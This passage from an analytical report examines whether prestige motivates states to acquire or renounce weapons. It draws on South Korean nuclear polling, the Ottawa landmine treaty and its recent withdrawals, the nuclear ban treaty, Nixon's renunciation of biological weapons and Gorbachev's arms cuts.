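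India's exception is weaker evidence of the bomb's benefits than it seems. Pakistan also tested in May 1998 and did not get one. India had a fast-growing economy, the United States wanted it as a partner as China grew stronger, and India had promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and continue its moratorium on tests. Those promises fit Park and Goulart's idea that a state with nuclear technology can gain by acting as a responsible custodian. The exception also mostly restored what India had lost by staying outside the NPT, since the treaty's non-nuclear members could already buy reactor fuel without waiting ten years for permission.

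India did not gain formal rank either. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, groups it with Pakistan and Israel as nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty's framework and asks whether North Korea has become the fourth. International law has no clear answer, so Mishra proposes a test based on the law of diplomatic recognition. The test is meant partly to keep governments from accidentally giving North Korea legitimacy when they negotiate with it. This concern would make little sense if the bomb brought recognition automatically.

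### Why South Koreans want the bomb

Most evidence on what ordinary people think nuclear weapons would bring comes from South Korea, where a majority has long said it wants them. The Asan Institute for Policy Studies' *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, found a record 80 percent in favour in February 2026. Gallup Korea found 65 percent in favour and 30 percent against that August, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). These were separate surveys by different organisations, so the difference doesn't mean that opinion shifted.

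Few pollsters ask people why they want nuclear weapons, but the Chicago Council on Global Affairs did so in South Korea for a 2022 report, *Thinking Nuclear*, and offered prestige as one of the answers. About a quarter of those who wanted a South Korean bomb chose prestige as their main reason. Roughly as many chose the threat from North Korea, and more chose other threats. Prestige was therefore a common motive, but most supporters gave a reason related to security.

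In a survey apparently from 2024, researchers at Seoul National University asked 1,785 people whether they would support building the bomb if it had various consequences. Support was 61.8 percent if the bomb would bring South Korea into the "nuclear club" and 52.6 percent if it would let the country counter North Korea on its own, according to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*. The newspaper attributes the higher figure to the prestige of ranking with the five permanent members of the Security Council.

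Prestige may explain only part of that nine-point gap. People who hear that their country would join the nuclear club may assume that the existing members would accept it, so there would be no lasting sanctions. They may also expect the club's members to be safer. The same survey suggests that assumptions about sanctions matter. When the researchers described sanctions that cut personal incomes by a quarter, support was 57.8 percent if the sanctions lasted six months and 37 percent if they were permanent.

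In the Asan survey, 63 percent still wanted a bomb if it meant international sanctions, and 52.2 percent if it meant American troops would leave. Most South Koreans therefore seem willing to accept penalties for breaking with the NPT. But sanctions hurt people's incomes as well as their country's reputation, so we can't tell from these answers how much disgrace alone would trouble them.

Security concerns can explain South Korean support for a nuclear bomb even among people who trust the United States. Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, analysed a 2023 poll in which about 90 percent of South Koreans believed Washington would respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack. People who were confident in American protection were no less likely to support a bomb, contrary to the usual theory of alliances. People were more likely to want one if they worried about shifts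 in world power or expected relations with North Korea to get worse. Kim and Jeong conclude that the public wants to act before the country's position weakens.

This explanation is mainly about security, although rank plays a small part. Kim and Jeong write that South Koreans fear the North will overtake them in "international standing" as well as in military strength and bargaining power. People who want to keep up with a dangerous rival may not separate the fear of losing rank from the fear for their security, but in a poll that allows only one answer they have to choose.

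Some South Koreans reject the bomb because of concerns about status. According to *Why Young South Koreans Are Cooling on the Bomb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, many young people associate nuclear weapons with regression and think that building them would destroy the respect their country has earned. They see the nuclear powers outside the NPT as an "undesired club" of isolated and sanctioned states. The Seoul National University researchers, by contrast, had asked people to imagine joining a club with Britain and France. Both groups may care equally about South Korea's rank and disagree only about which countries it would be grouped with. Sagan made a similar argument when he contrasted France with Ukraine.

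Many Americans might approve of South Korea's restraint. In a survey of 1,207 Americans in August and September 2026, 71 percent opposed a South Korean nuclear bomb, while 58 percent supported the country's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). So South Korea could acquire an impressive military technology without offending most Americans, as long as it did not build the bomb. But respondents may have opposed the bomb because they fear war, and may think no better of South Korea for going without it.

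### What the experts say

South Korean experts are much less likely than the public to support acquiring nuclear weapons. Cha (2024), in *Eyes Wide Open*, surveyed 175 scholars, think-tank researchers, legislators, business leaders and current or former officials. In that survey, 34 percent said South Korea should acquire nuclear weapons and just over half said it should not. Public support had averaged 61 percent in 36 polls since September 2017.

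Cha offered experts who opposed the bomb five possible reasons for their view. The most popular, chosen by 43 percent, was the sanctions and loss of status that would follow a break with the NPT, ahead of damage to the American alliance and the risk of an arms race. Among experts who supported the bomb, only 2 percent cited status or prestige, while 95 percent thought it would make the country more secure.

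If we take these answers at face value, the fear of losing status deters experts from supporting the bomb more than the hope of gaining status attracts them to it. That makes sense for a country that has belonged to the NPT since 1975, because staying in the treaty brings it no new admiration.

Cha put sanctions and status into one answer, so officials who cared only about exports would have chosen the same answer as those who cared only about respect. Cha (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, treats the result as a sign of how much experts value South Korea's place in a "rules-based international order", but the question can't establish that much. The figure for prestige is also unreliable, because it rests on about 60 supporters, among whom 2 percent is one person. Experts answering an American think tank may also have been reluctant to admit that they wanted a bomb for prestige.

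Cha's respondents attached more importance to American protection than their first answers suggest. More than half of those who did not support the bomb said they would change their minds if the United States seemed ready to abandon South Korea. The 46 percent who would stay opposed may include the people most committed to a non-nuclear identity, but some of them probably thought a bomb would make things worse, since 71 percent of non-supporters did not believe it would make the country safe.

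A newer CSIS survey, which ended in October 2025, found even less enthusiasm. In South Korea 75 percent of experts, and in Japan nearly 80 percent, opposed a national bomb or were unsure, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026). But support in either country could rise quickly if the other built one, possibly by more than if the United States withdrew troops. That could reflect rivalry for rank as well as fear, especially as both countries are American allies. Supporters themselves gave security reasons, with South Koreans mainly citing North Korea and Japanese citing doubts about America's long-term commitment.

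### Experiments on the ban treaty

In polls, people who already oppose the bomb will pick whatever reason sounds best. Survey experiments can get around this problem by dividing respondents at random, giving each group a different message and comparing the answers. Any difference larger than chance would produce should come from the message.

Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, tested how firmly the Japanese public supports the ban treaty, which Japan's government has refused to join. They surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. One group of 260 read no message before being asked whether Japan should join, and 75 percent said yes. The other groups each first read one of four messages against joining.

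- The security message warned that the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella.
- The institutional message called the treaty weak and pointed out that it had no effective way to verify disarmament.
- The norms message warned that the treaty might damage the long-standing rules of the NPT.
- The social-pressure message claimed, falsely, that 74 percent of people who answered like the respondent did not support the treaty. The researchers corrected this afterwards.

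None of the messages had a detectable effect. Support was between 72 and 75 percent in every group. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but they probably would have detected one of 15. The survey also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons may be strongest.

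Americans were easier to persuade. In a parallel experiment with 1,219 people, the security and institutional messages each cut support for the treaty by nearly 20 percentage points. In *Antinormative Messaging Group Cues and Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons report that messages about other people's opinions also shifted attitudes, though official criticism of the treaty's substance worked best. None of the messages did much to change people's opposition to nuclear weapons themselves.

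The experiment can't separate two possible explanations for the contrast. Rejecting nuclear weapons may be part of how many Japanese people see their country, and an identity should hold up better against argument and unpopularity than a passing preference. Japanese people have also heard the arguments for and against nuclear weapons for decades, and people are less likely to change their minds on rereading an argument they have already considered.

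It also tested whether pressure could weaken people's support for restraint, but didn't test whether the promise of admiration could increase it. To test that, researchers would have to tell one group that joining the treaty would raise Japan's standing abroad and another that it would make no difference. Even then, respondents would be deciding whether to risk an ally's protection rather than whether to give up nuclear weapons, because Japan has none.

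### From voters to leaders

Cha thinks experts' opinions matter more than the public's because experts have access to decision-makers, specialised knowledge and influence over how others discuss security. In South Korea, about a quarter of the bomb's supporters in the Chicago Council's public poll cited prestige, but almost none of those in Cha's survey of experts did. The gap between experts and the public is smaller in Japan, where about 80 percent of the public also opposes acquiring nuclear weapons.

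If voters reward a rise in their country's status, an ambitious politician has a reason to seek one even without caring about prestige personally. Ward, who objects to treating a state as if it were one person, points out that scholars disagree about whether voters care about their country's rank at all, and that few have tested it. Powers and Renshon took up the question in *International Status Concerns and Domestic Support for Political Leaders* (2023). Evidence that voters reward status would help explain the pursuit of weapons as well as restraint, because a leader could try to please the same voters with either. Indira Gandhi's popularity, for example, rose after India's nuclear test in 1974.

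Renshon also ran an experiment, reported in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015), that compared political and military leaders from an executive programme at Harvard with similar people who were not leaders. Participants made decisions for real money in a story about war and peace. Fear of losing status made people more likely to keep putting money into a failing course of action, but those with more power were less affected.

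This suggests that concern for status can discourage a government from giving up a weapons programme even when the programme is going badly. A government that has spent years on a bomb and boasted about it may continue to avoid humiliation, and would find it easier to stop if it could present the decision as an achievement. Sweden's politicians could do this through disarmament diplomacy. However, the experiment involved individuals and their money, whereas a cabinet has treasury officials and generals who can argue against spending more on a failing programme.

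Surveys are better evidence of what leaders could do without serious political backlash than of what they want. A South Korean president can learn from them that most voters would welcome a nuclear bomb, but that most of the experts advising on it would not.

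## The landmine ban and the nuclear ban treaty: who joined, who stayed out and who left

Campaigners and smaller states created the 1997 Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel landmines and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons largely without the great powers. Neither treaty can compel a government to join, so supporters rely on praising members and shaming everyone else. Landmines are the better test of whether this works, because many governments had stocks of them to destroy, while no country has given up a nuclear weapon to join the nuclear ban.

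### A ban with a deadline

By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree, including those that used mines most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Delegates adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December. The treaty came into force in March 1999, faster than any multilateral arms treaty before it.

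Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government can't join and keep mines for one dangerous border. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

The political scientist Richard Price gave an influential account of the campaign against landmines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Campaigners publicised what mines did to civilians and linked them to weapons that already had a bad name, such as poison gas. They then asked governments to justify in public why they needed mines, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep them. Price argues that persuasion was only one reason the campaign succeeded. As more governments renounced mines, people came to expect this of responsible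 states, and some governments joined because they wanted to be seen as responsible.

The treaty's rapid spread fits Price's account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The Cold War had ended, few of the signatories expected an invasion, and most armies thought they could manage with other weapons. Canada, which had no hostile neighbour, destroyed 92,551 mines in 1997.

Canada got the most visible credit. It signed and ratified the treaty on the first day, and most people call it the Ottawa Treaty. Unlike Pierre Trudeau's 1978 proposals, Axworthy's plan could go ahead without the superpowers, so Canada had a result to be admired for. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, but hardly anyone names the treaty after that city. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 1997 Peace Prize to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, rather than to either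 government. In remarks quoted in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams shared the credit with the small and middle powers that had worked with campaigners.

It is harder to show that this admiration raised either country's status. Canada won a two-year seat on the UN Security Council in 1998, but it had won a seat about once a decade since the 1940s.

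### What the holdouts did

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas never joined the landmine ban. Britain and France did, so other governments could not dismiss all of its members as militarily unimportant.

President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on, but the United States stayed out of the treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Yet for more than two decades it behaved almost like a member. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, explains that it used banned mines only in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones and transferred none until 2024. It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. This is some of the best evidence that stigma can influence a great power, though during those years the United States fought few wars in which it needed mines to hold ground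 against a large army.

American restraint has since weakened. In late 2024 President Biden's administration announced that it would send banned mines to Ukraine as a limited exception. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American commanders decide when to use mines, anywhere in the world. The United States faced no new threat of invasion, so the change of government explains this reversal better than a change in danger.

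Stigma has done little to restrain Russia, which has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, also found new use by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It found that Ukraine, a member since 2005 and now fighting for survival, had used them too, which breaks the treaty's main rule. The United States kept that rule for years without joining the treaty.

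### Russia's neighbours leave

Five countries that border Russia have now left the treaty, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
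| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland all gave security as their reason for leaving the landmine ban. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawing to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to a joint statement quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). Estonia told the UN it was acting in "exceptional circumstances" created by Russia's war. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites an assessment of the country's defence needs.

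Russia's neighbours also had a legal reason to leave early. A member at war can't withdraw until the war ends. This rule already prevented Ukraine from withdrawing, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected the suspension as unlawful. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian think tank, concludes that Russia's neighbours left while they still lawfully could. A government that did not care about its reputation could have stayed in and broken the rules once a war began.

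None of the five argued that landmines had become respectable. Finland said it was still committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims and would continue to support mine clearance. The Baltic states promised to keep helping victims of conflicts, and Lithuania, in a statement quoted by The Odessa Journal, called its commitment to "responsible defense" unwavering. These promises were easy to make, but they suggest that the governments still wanted to be seen as good international citizens.

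The defence ministers were also addressing Moscow when they said their decision sent "a clear message" that their countries were prepared to use every necessary measure to defend themselves. Delval and Rogers think the publicity was partly meant to deter an attack. Leaving quietly would have been better for the five states' humanitarian image, but it would have done less for their reputation for being ready to fight.

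The withdrawals drew a lot of criticism. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was "gravely alarmed". In June 2025, a Cambodian landmine survivor gave the treaty's president an appeal in defence of the treaty signed by 101 Nobel laureates. At their annual meeting that December, the members formally expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the statement was too weak.

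The governments that mattered most to the five departing states criticised them more gently. Canada, which leads NATO's forces in Latvia, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its threats to other neighbours. Even MAG, a mine-clearance charity, acknowledged their "legitimate fears".

Lithuania shows little sign of having lost standing since leaving the landmine ban. It and Iceland lead a coalition of 23 countries that supports mine clearance in Ukraine, and Lithuania will host the next international conference on the subject in November 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania to host fifth Ukraine mine action conference in Vilnius* (2026). Lithuania has given about €77 million of the €154 million the coalition has raised, so its partners have good reason to keep it in a leading role whatever they think of its exit.

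Belarus has stayed in the landmine ban. It finished destroying its 3.4 million mines in 2017, with help from the European Union, Canada, Lithuania and others, as Ivanova (2026) writes for a Minsk think tank. This has done little for Belarus's standing in the West, where governments judge it by its support for Russia's war. Lithuania's case also suggests that membership affects a country's standing less than its other policies do, since allies who approved of those policies mostly forgave its exit.

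### Making the bomb shameful

Campaigners against nuclear weapons copied the landmine campaign. They founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, and governments including Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and the environment. The resulting treaty bans developing, making, possessing, testing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its supporters hoped it would make possession shameful, and that shame would start a debate inside the nuclear-armed democracies. They did not expect it to disarm anyone directly. ICAN's director at the time, Beatrice Fihn, argued that stigma can make a weapon "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world".

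Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, use sociological research to ask whether the nuclear ban treaty could create a stigma. A stigma is a deeply discrediting attribute. To create one, a group labels a difference, attaches a negative stereotype to it, separates "us" from "them" and treats "them" as inferior. The group needs enough power to do this, and the people it stigmatises must share its beliefs about what is shameful.

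Nuclear-armed states don't share those beliefs. As mayor of London, Boris Johnson warned that scrapping Britain's nuclear force would mean "a public and visible diminution of global authority". Sauer and Reveraert accept that nuclear weapons can't be truly stigmatized while the nuclear powers see them as prestigious, but they argue that a large majority of states acting together has a power of its own. That is true in a UN vote, but the landmine campaign also had the support of Britain and France, and the nuclear ban has no comparable members.

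Sauer and Reveraert describe four ways in which a state can resist stigma. It can avoid the subject, as Israel does with its unacknowledged arsenal. It can reject the stigma outright, as the United States, Britain and France did when they declared, on the day the nuclear ban treaty was adopted, that they would never join. It can claim that the weapons serve a higher purpose, such as preserving peace. Or it can blame someone else, as India does when it points to China and Pakistan. But a state that felt no shame might do any of these things, so the four responses are not evidence that the stigma has begun to have an effect.

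South Africa is their main example of a nuclear state that accepted stigma, but it fits poorly because its bombs were secret and other governments shunned it mainly over apartheid.

By September 2025, 74 states, including South Africa and Kazakhstan, had joined the nuclear ban, and another 25 had signed but not ratified it. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and neither has any NATO member, including Sweden, which helped negotiate the treaty and entered NATO in 2024. No nuclear-armed state attended the negotiations, although North Korea had voted at the UN in 2016 to hold them.

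The treaty's supporters have had more success with voters and banks. In the Netherlands, which stores American nuclear weapons, a petition with 40,000 signatures led to a parliamentary debate in April 2016. The Netherlands then became the only NATO member to join the negotiations, although it cast the only vote against the finished treaty. Campaigners listed 18 financial institutions as fully excluding nuclear-weapons companies in 2016, up from 8 in 2014, but they still listed 390 as offenders. In 2018 KBC, a large Belgian bank, cited the treaty when it decided to sell all its investments in such companies. Selling shares in a weapons maker is, however, a much smaller sacrifice for a bank than giving up a nuclear deterrent is for a government.

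Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the nuclear power most likely to give in to pressure, partly because the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn was a lifelong opponent of the bomb. Labour lost the 2019 election under Corbyn and returned to office in 2024 under a leader committed to keeping the weapons. In experiments, ordinary Americans' support for the nuclear ban treaty fell easily when they heard arguments against it. So far, shame has not changed any nuclear-armed state's policy on possession.

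### When membership has a price

Most members of either treaty gave up little by joining, so the countries worth studying are those that joined or stayed even though they had reason to want the weapon.

By this standard, the five exits show that standing mattered less to those governments than the military value they saw in mines, not that it had never mattered. The Baltic states joined the landmine ban around the time they entered NATO and the European Union, when joining the ban was part of looking like a respectable European country. They waited three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to decide to leave. Concern for their image may have contributed to the delay, although their armed forces also needed time to study how useful mines had been in the war.

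Lebanon, by contrast, joined the landmine treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, although its government had cited the security situation as an obstacle to joining since the early 2000s. Members can't withdraw during a war, so Lebanon could not leave while the fighting lasted. The treaty's president called the decision "courageous and symbolic", and Türk also praised it.

Lebanon also had other motives. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), and the treaty requires members that can afford it to help care for survivors. Lebanon had never produced mines, so it had no industry to close. Lebanon is still the clearest recent case of a state joining a weapons ban while under serious threat, but nobody has published the internal papers that would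 show how much its leaders cared about the praise.

Norway shares an Arctic border with Russia and has stayed in the landmine ban treaty, which Finland left. Norway hosted the negotiations, so leaving would embarrass it more than it did Finland. But Norway also has less use for mines, because its border with Russia is only about 200 km long, while Finland's is more than 1,300 km.

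## When great powers sought standing through restraint

Most states that have renounced weapons were small or middle powers. Their restraint left the strongest countries' arsenals unchanged, whereas only the few countries able to build a frontier technology can hold it back. Prosser left the major powers out of his theory because he expected them to see nuclear disarmament as a demotion. But the United States, the Soviet Union and China have each accepted a more limited restraint when their leaders were thinking about world opinion.

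### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. He also promised not to be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. No treaty required any of this, and rivals had offered nothing in return.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects many of the declassified papers on the decision. They show that Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review behind it in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. The Vietnam War, in which American forces were using tear gas and herbicides, had already made these programmes unpopular. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the UN, later warned that his delegation would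 face considerable difficulties if the policy stayed unsettled, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

In October the National Security Council staff summarised the options and judged that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". The agents were hard to control, and their effects were hard to predict. They would add little to an all-out nuclear war and worked too slowly to be much use in retaliation. The staff called the political damage from keeping a full capability "unacceptable" and saw no military advantage to offset it. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

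The papers cite both world opinion and the military uselessness of biological weapons, and that case alone doesn't show which mattered more. But the same officials were reviewing other weapons at the time, with the same critics in mind.

| Weapon | Military value, as the staff saw it | Political cost | What Nixon did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal biological agents | None clearly defined | Unacceptable | Gave them up |
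| Incapacitating biological agents | Little, except against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate | High | Gave them up |
| Lethal chemical weapons | Some, as a threat of retaliation in kind | Prohibitive for a policy of first use; friction with allies over storage | Renounced first use and kept stocks for retaliation |
| Tear gas | Made it easier to kill the enemy in Vietnam with fewer American casualties | Criticism from many countries | Went on using it |

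Political damage was a reason for restraint in every row, but Nixon gave up a weapon completely only where his advisers saw almost no use for it. He kept tear gas, which was useful to an army at war, even though it was causing the most immediate trouble abroad. World opinion seems to have been enough to tip the decision only when a weapon was nearly worthless.

The administration took care that the weapons it kept did not reduce the credit it received for those it gave up. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decisions, told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately. Laird defended the change partly by pointing to its "potential humanitarian dividends". In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. Officials had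 been able to classify them as chemicals, so the decision closed an embarrassing loophole. But the United States again gave up little, since the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in the American programme worth further research.

Nixon and his advisers clearly wanted recognition. Before the decision, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to publicise it widely to overcome the scepticism earlier American policy had created. In December DuBridge also wanted good publicity for the destruction of the stocks, so that the world would keep believing in the new policy. These memos are about reputation more than rank. Nixon himself seems to have been thinking about his rank among presidents. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recorded in his diary that Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this because Johnson "didn't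 have the confidence of the people or the world leaders". Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so it can't have remained very important to their view of what they had done for the country.

Strategic self-interest is a better rival explanation than saving money, since the Defense Department expected to cut biological research only from about $20 million a year to $10 million. Biological agents were cheap, and the National Security Council staff thought that virtually any industrial country could make them. The United States, with its huge nuclear arsenal, had good reason to discourage a weapon that might let poorer countries threaten its cities. Nixon also had another way to deter a germ attack. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would answer one with nuclear weapons.

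### The Soviet programme grows

The announcement made Yost's work at the UN easier, although tear gas remained a problem there. It also helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, Moscow dropped its opposition in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. But the American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

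At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

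Concern for its image had long led the Soviet Union to hide its biological weapons rather than give them up. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that his country was "fully prepared" to use them against an aggressor who used them first. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, his superiors thought this a gross indiscretion because Moscow was trying to give the impression that only capitalist states had such weapons.

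Nobody outside Russia knows exactly why Moscow expanded its programme just as Washington was closing its own, because the records of the decision are still secret. Zilinskas considers the threats Soviet leaders perceived and how the country acquired weapons. He also points to biologists who "played the military card". Soviet biology had fallen behind, and these biologists could get support for genetic engineering by promising the armed forces better pathogens. This last explanation is close to Sagan's domestic politics model.

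Soviet officials may also have doubted that Nixon meant what he said. Until mid-1971, well after his announcement, American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to expand. The CIA had also kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's ban. Wampler thinks that revelations of this kind probably encouraged the Soviet programme, but Senate hearings exposed the stock only in 1975, four years after the expansion began.

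Even without these blunders, Moscow could not have checked whether the United States, with its hundreds of biological laboratories, had given up the weapons, and Washington could not check on Moscow. The United States did give them up and received some admiration for it, but the Soviet Union gained the standing of a treaty member while keeping its weapons.

### Gorbachev's new thinking

Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March, stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and carried on testing. Gorbachev extended it several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site. In February 1987, after more than twenty American tests, the Soviet Union resumed testing.

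Gorbachev had more success with cuts in weapons and troops. Snyder (1988) counts Gorbachev's acceptance of Reagan's "zero option" for intermediate-range missiles as one of his substantial concessions. The zero option became the basis of a treaty in December 1987, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year after the treaty, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever other countries did.

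Gorbachev presented these steps as part of a "new thinking", in which states would cooperate on global problems instead of preparing for an inevitable conflict between capitalism and socialism. Larson and Shevchenko argue that he chose this radical philosophy over more conventional reforms because it offered the Soviet Union a way to remain great while it retreated, by leading the world in setting out the principles of a new order. In social identity theory, this strategy is called creativity.

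Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material decline was the main cause and that the new ideas largely reflected it. They think earlier scholars underestimated the pressure on Moscow. The Soviet Union was falling behind economically, and it was also missing out as Western and Japanese companies spread research and production across many countries. It had little chance of taking part in this while it was the West's main enemy.

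Brooks and Wohlforth's most useful evidence concerns the "old thinkers", the hard-line officials who faced the same economic pressures as Gorbachev but resisted his ideas. If even they accepted that the country had to spend less on its armed forces and its empire, the new thinking was not needed to bring about the retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth found wide agreement among political leaders that these cuts were necessary, though scholars dispute whether the military agreed. The timing also supports their case. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, reports the argument that Moscow had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev took office. During the Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues had also privately abandoned the policy of using force to keep Eastern European governments communist.

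English replied in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth favor material causes over the influence of Gorbachev and the other new thinkers. There is also some doubt about how urgent the decline was. An American Affairs review of Vladislav Zubok's history of the Soviet collapse quotes another historian's description of the country as "lethargically stable". Zubok argues that Gorbachev's reforms, rather than the problems they were meant to fix, brought the system down. If so, a more cautious leader might have delayed the retreat for years.

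Decline explains well why the Soviet Union cut its forces, and it would probably have led to cuts under another leader. But it explains less well why Gorbachev announced so many of the cuts as gifts to humanity instead of trading each one for a Western concession. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that material pressure never settles every choice, so a wish for standing may still have shaped how the Soviet Union retreated.

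Decline explains the test moratorium less well than the other steps, because stopping tests saved little money. Gorbachev began it on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, which also suggests that he wanted an audience. But he had a military reason too, because a mutual ban would have slowed American work on new warheads and on some of the more exotic ideas for Reagan's planned missile defences. And he ended the moratorium when the United States would not join it.

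### Admired abroad, rejected at home

For a few years Gorbachev was probably the most admired statesman in the world. After his UN speech the *New York Times* compared his vision to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points. Crowds cheered him in West Germany in 1989, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1990. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *The Soviets' Bid for Global Power* says American recognition was "absolutely crucial for the Soviets' sense of greatness" because the United States was itself a superpower.

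Western admiration for Gorbachev did not bring the Soviet Union lasting status. Western governments praised him largely for conceding what they had long wanted, and they went on ranking states by wealth and power. In July 1991 he met G7 leaders in London but came home without the large-scale aid he needed. The Soviet Union broke up that December. Many people in the West continued to admire him personally until his death in 2022, but Russia inherited little of that goodwill.

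Gorbachev's prestige faded sooner at home than abroad. By 1990 Soviet citizens faced food shortages and republics were demanding independence, and foreign praise did not make up for these problems. When he ran for president of Russia in 1996, he received about half a percent of the vote. The voters included people his foreign policy had hurt, among them officers whose units were disbanded and workers in arms factories.

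Gorbachev's standing abroad depended partly on the public not knowing about the illegal Soviet biological weapons programme. Leitenberg writes that Soviet documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew about it. In 1986 Soviet officials discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. After the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. The American and British governments kept these exchanges private, and he received the Nobel Prize while they were still going on.

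This does not mean the rest of Gorbachev's restraint was insincere. Soviet officers routinely lied to the political leadership about the programme, and by 1990 he was too weak to confront the armed forces over another issue. But the episode shows that a leader who sincerely valued his reputation as a peacemaker could still protect a forbidden weapon when exposure would be humiliating and closing the programme would lose him allies at home. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

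### China signs the test ban

China gave up nuclear testing from a weaker position than the other nuclear powers. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and more than a thousand by the United States, so a ban would leave it with far less data for improving its warheads. China was still testing when treaty talks began in Geneva in 1994.

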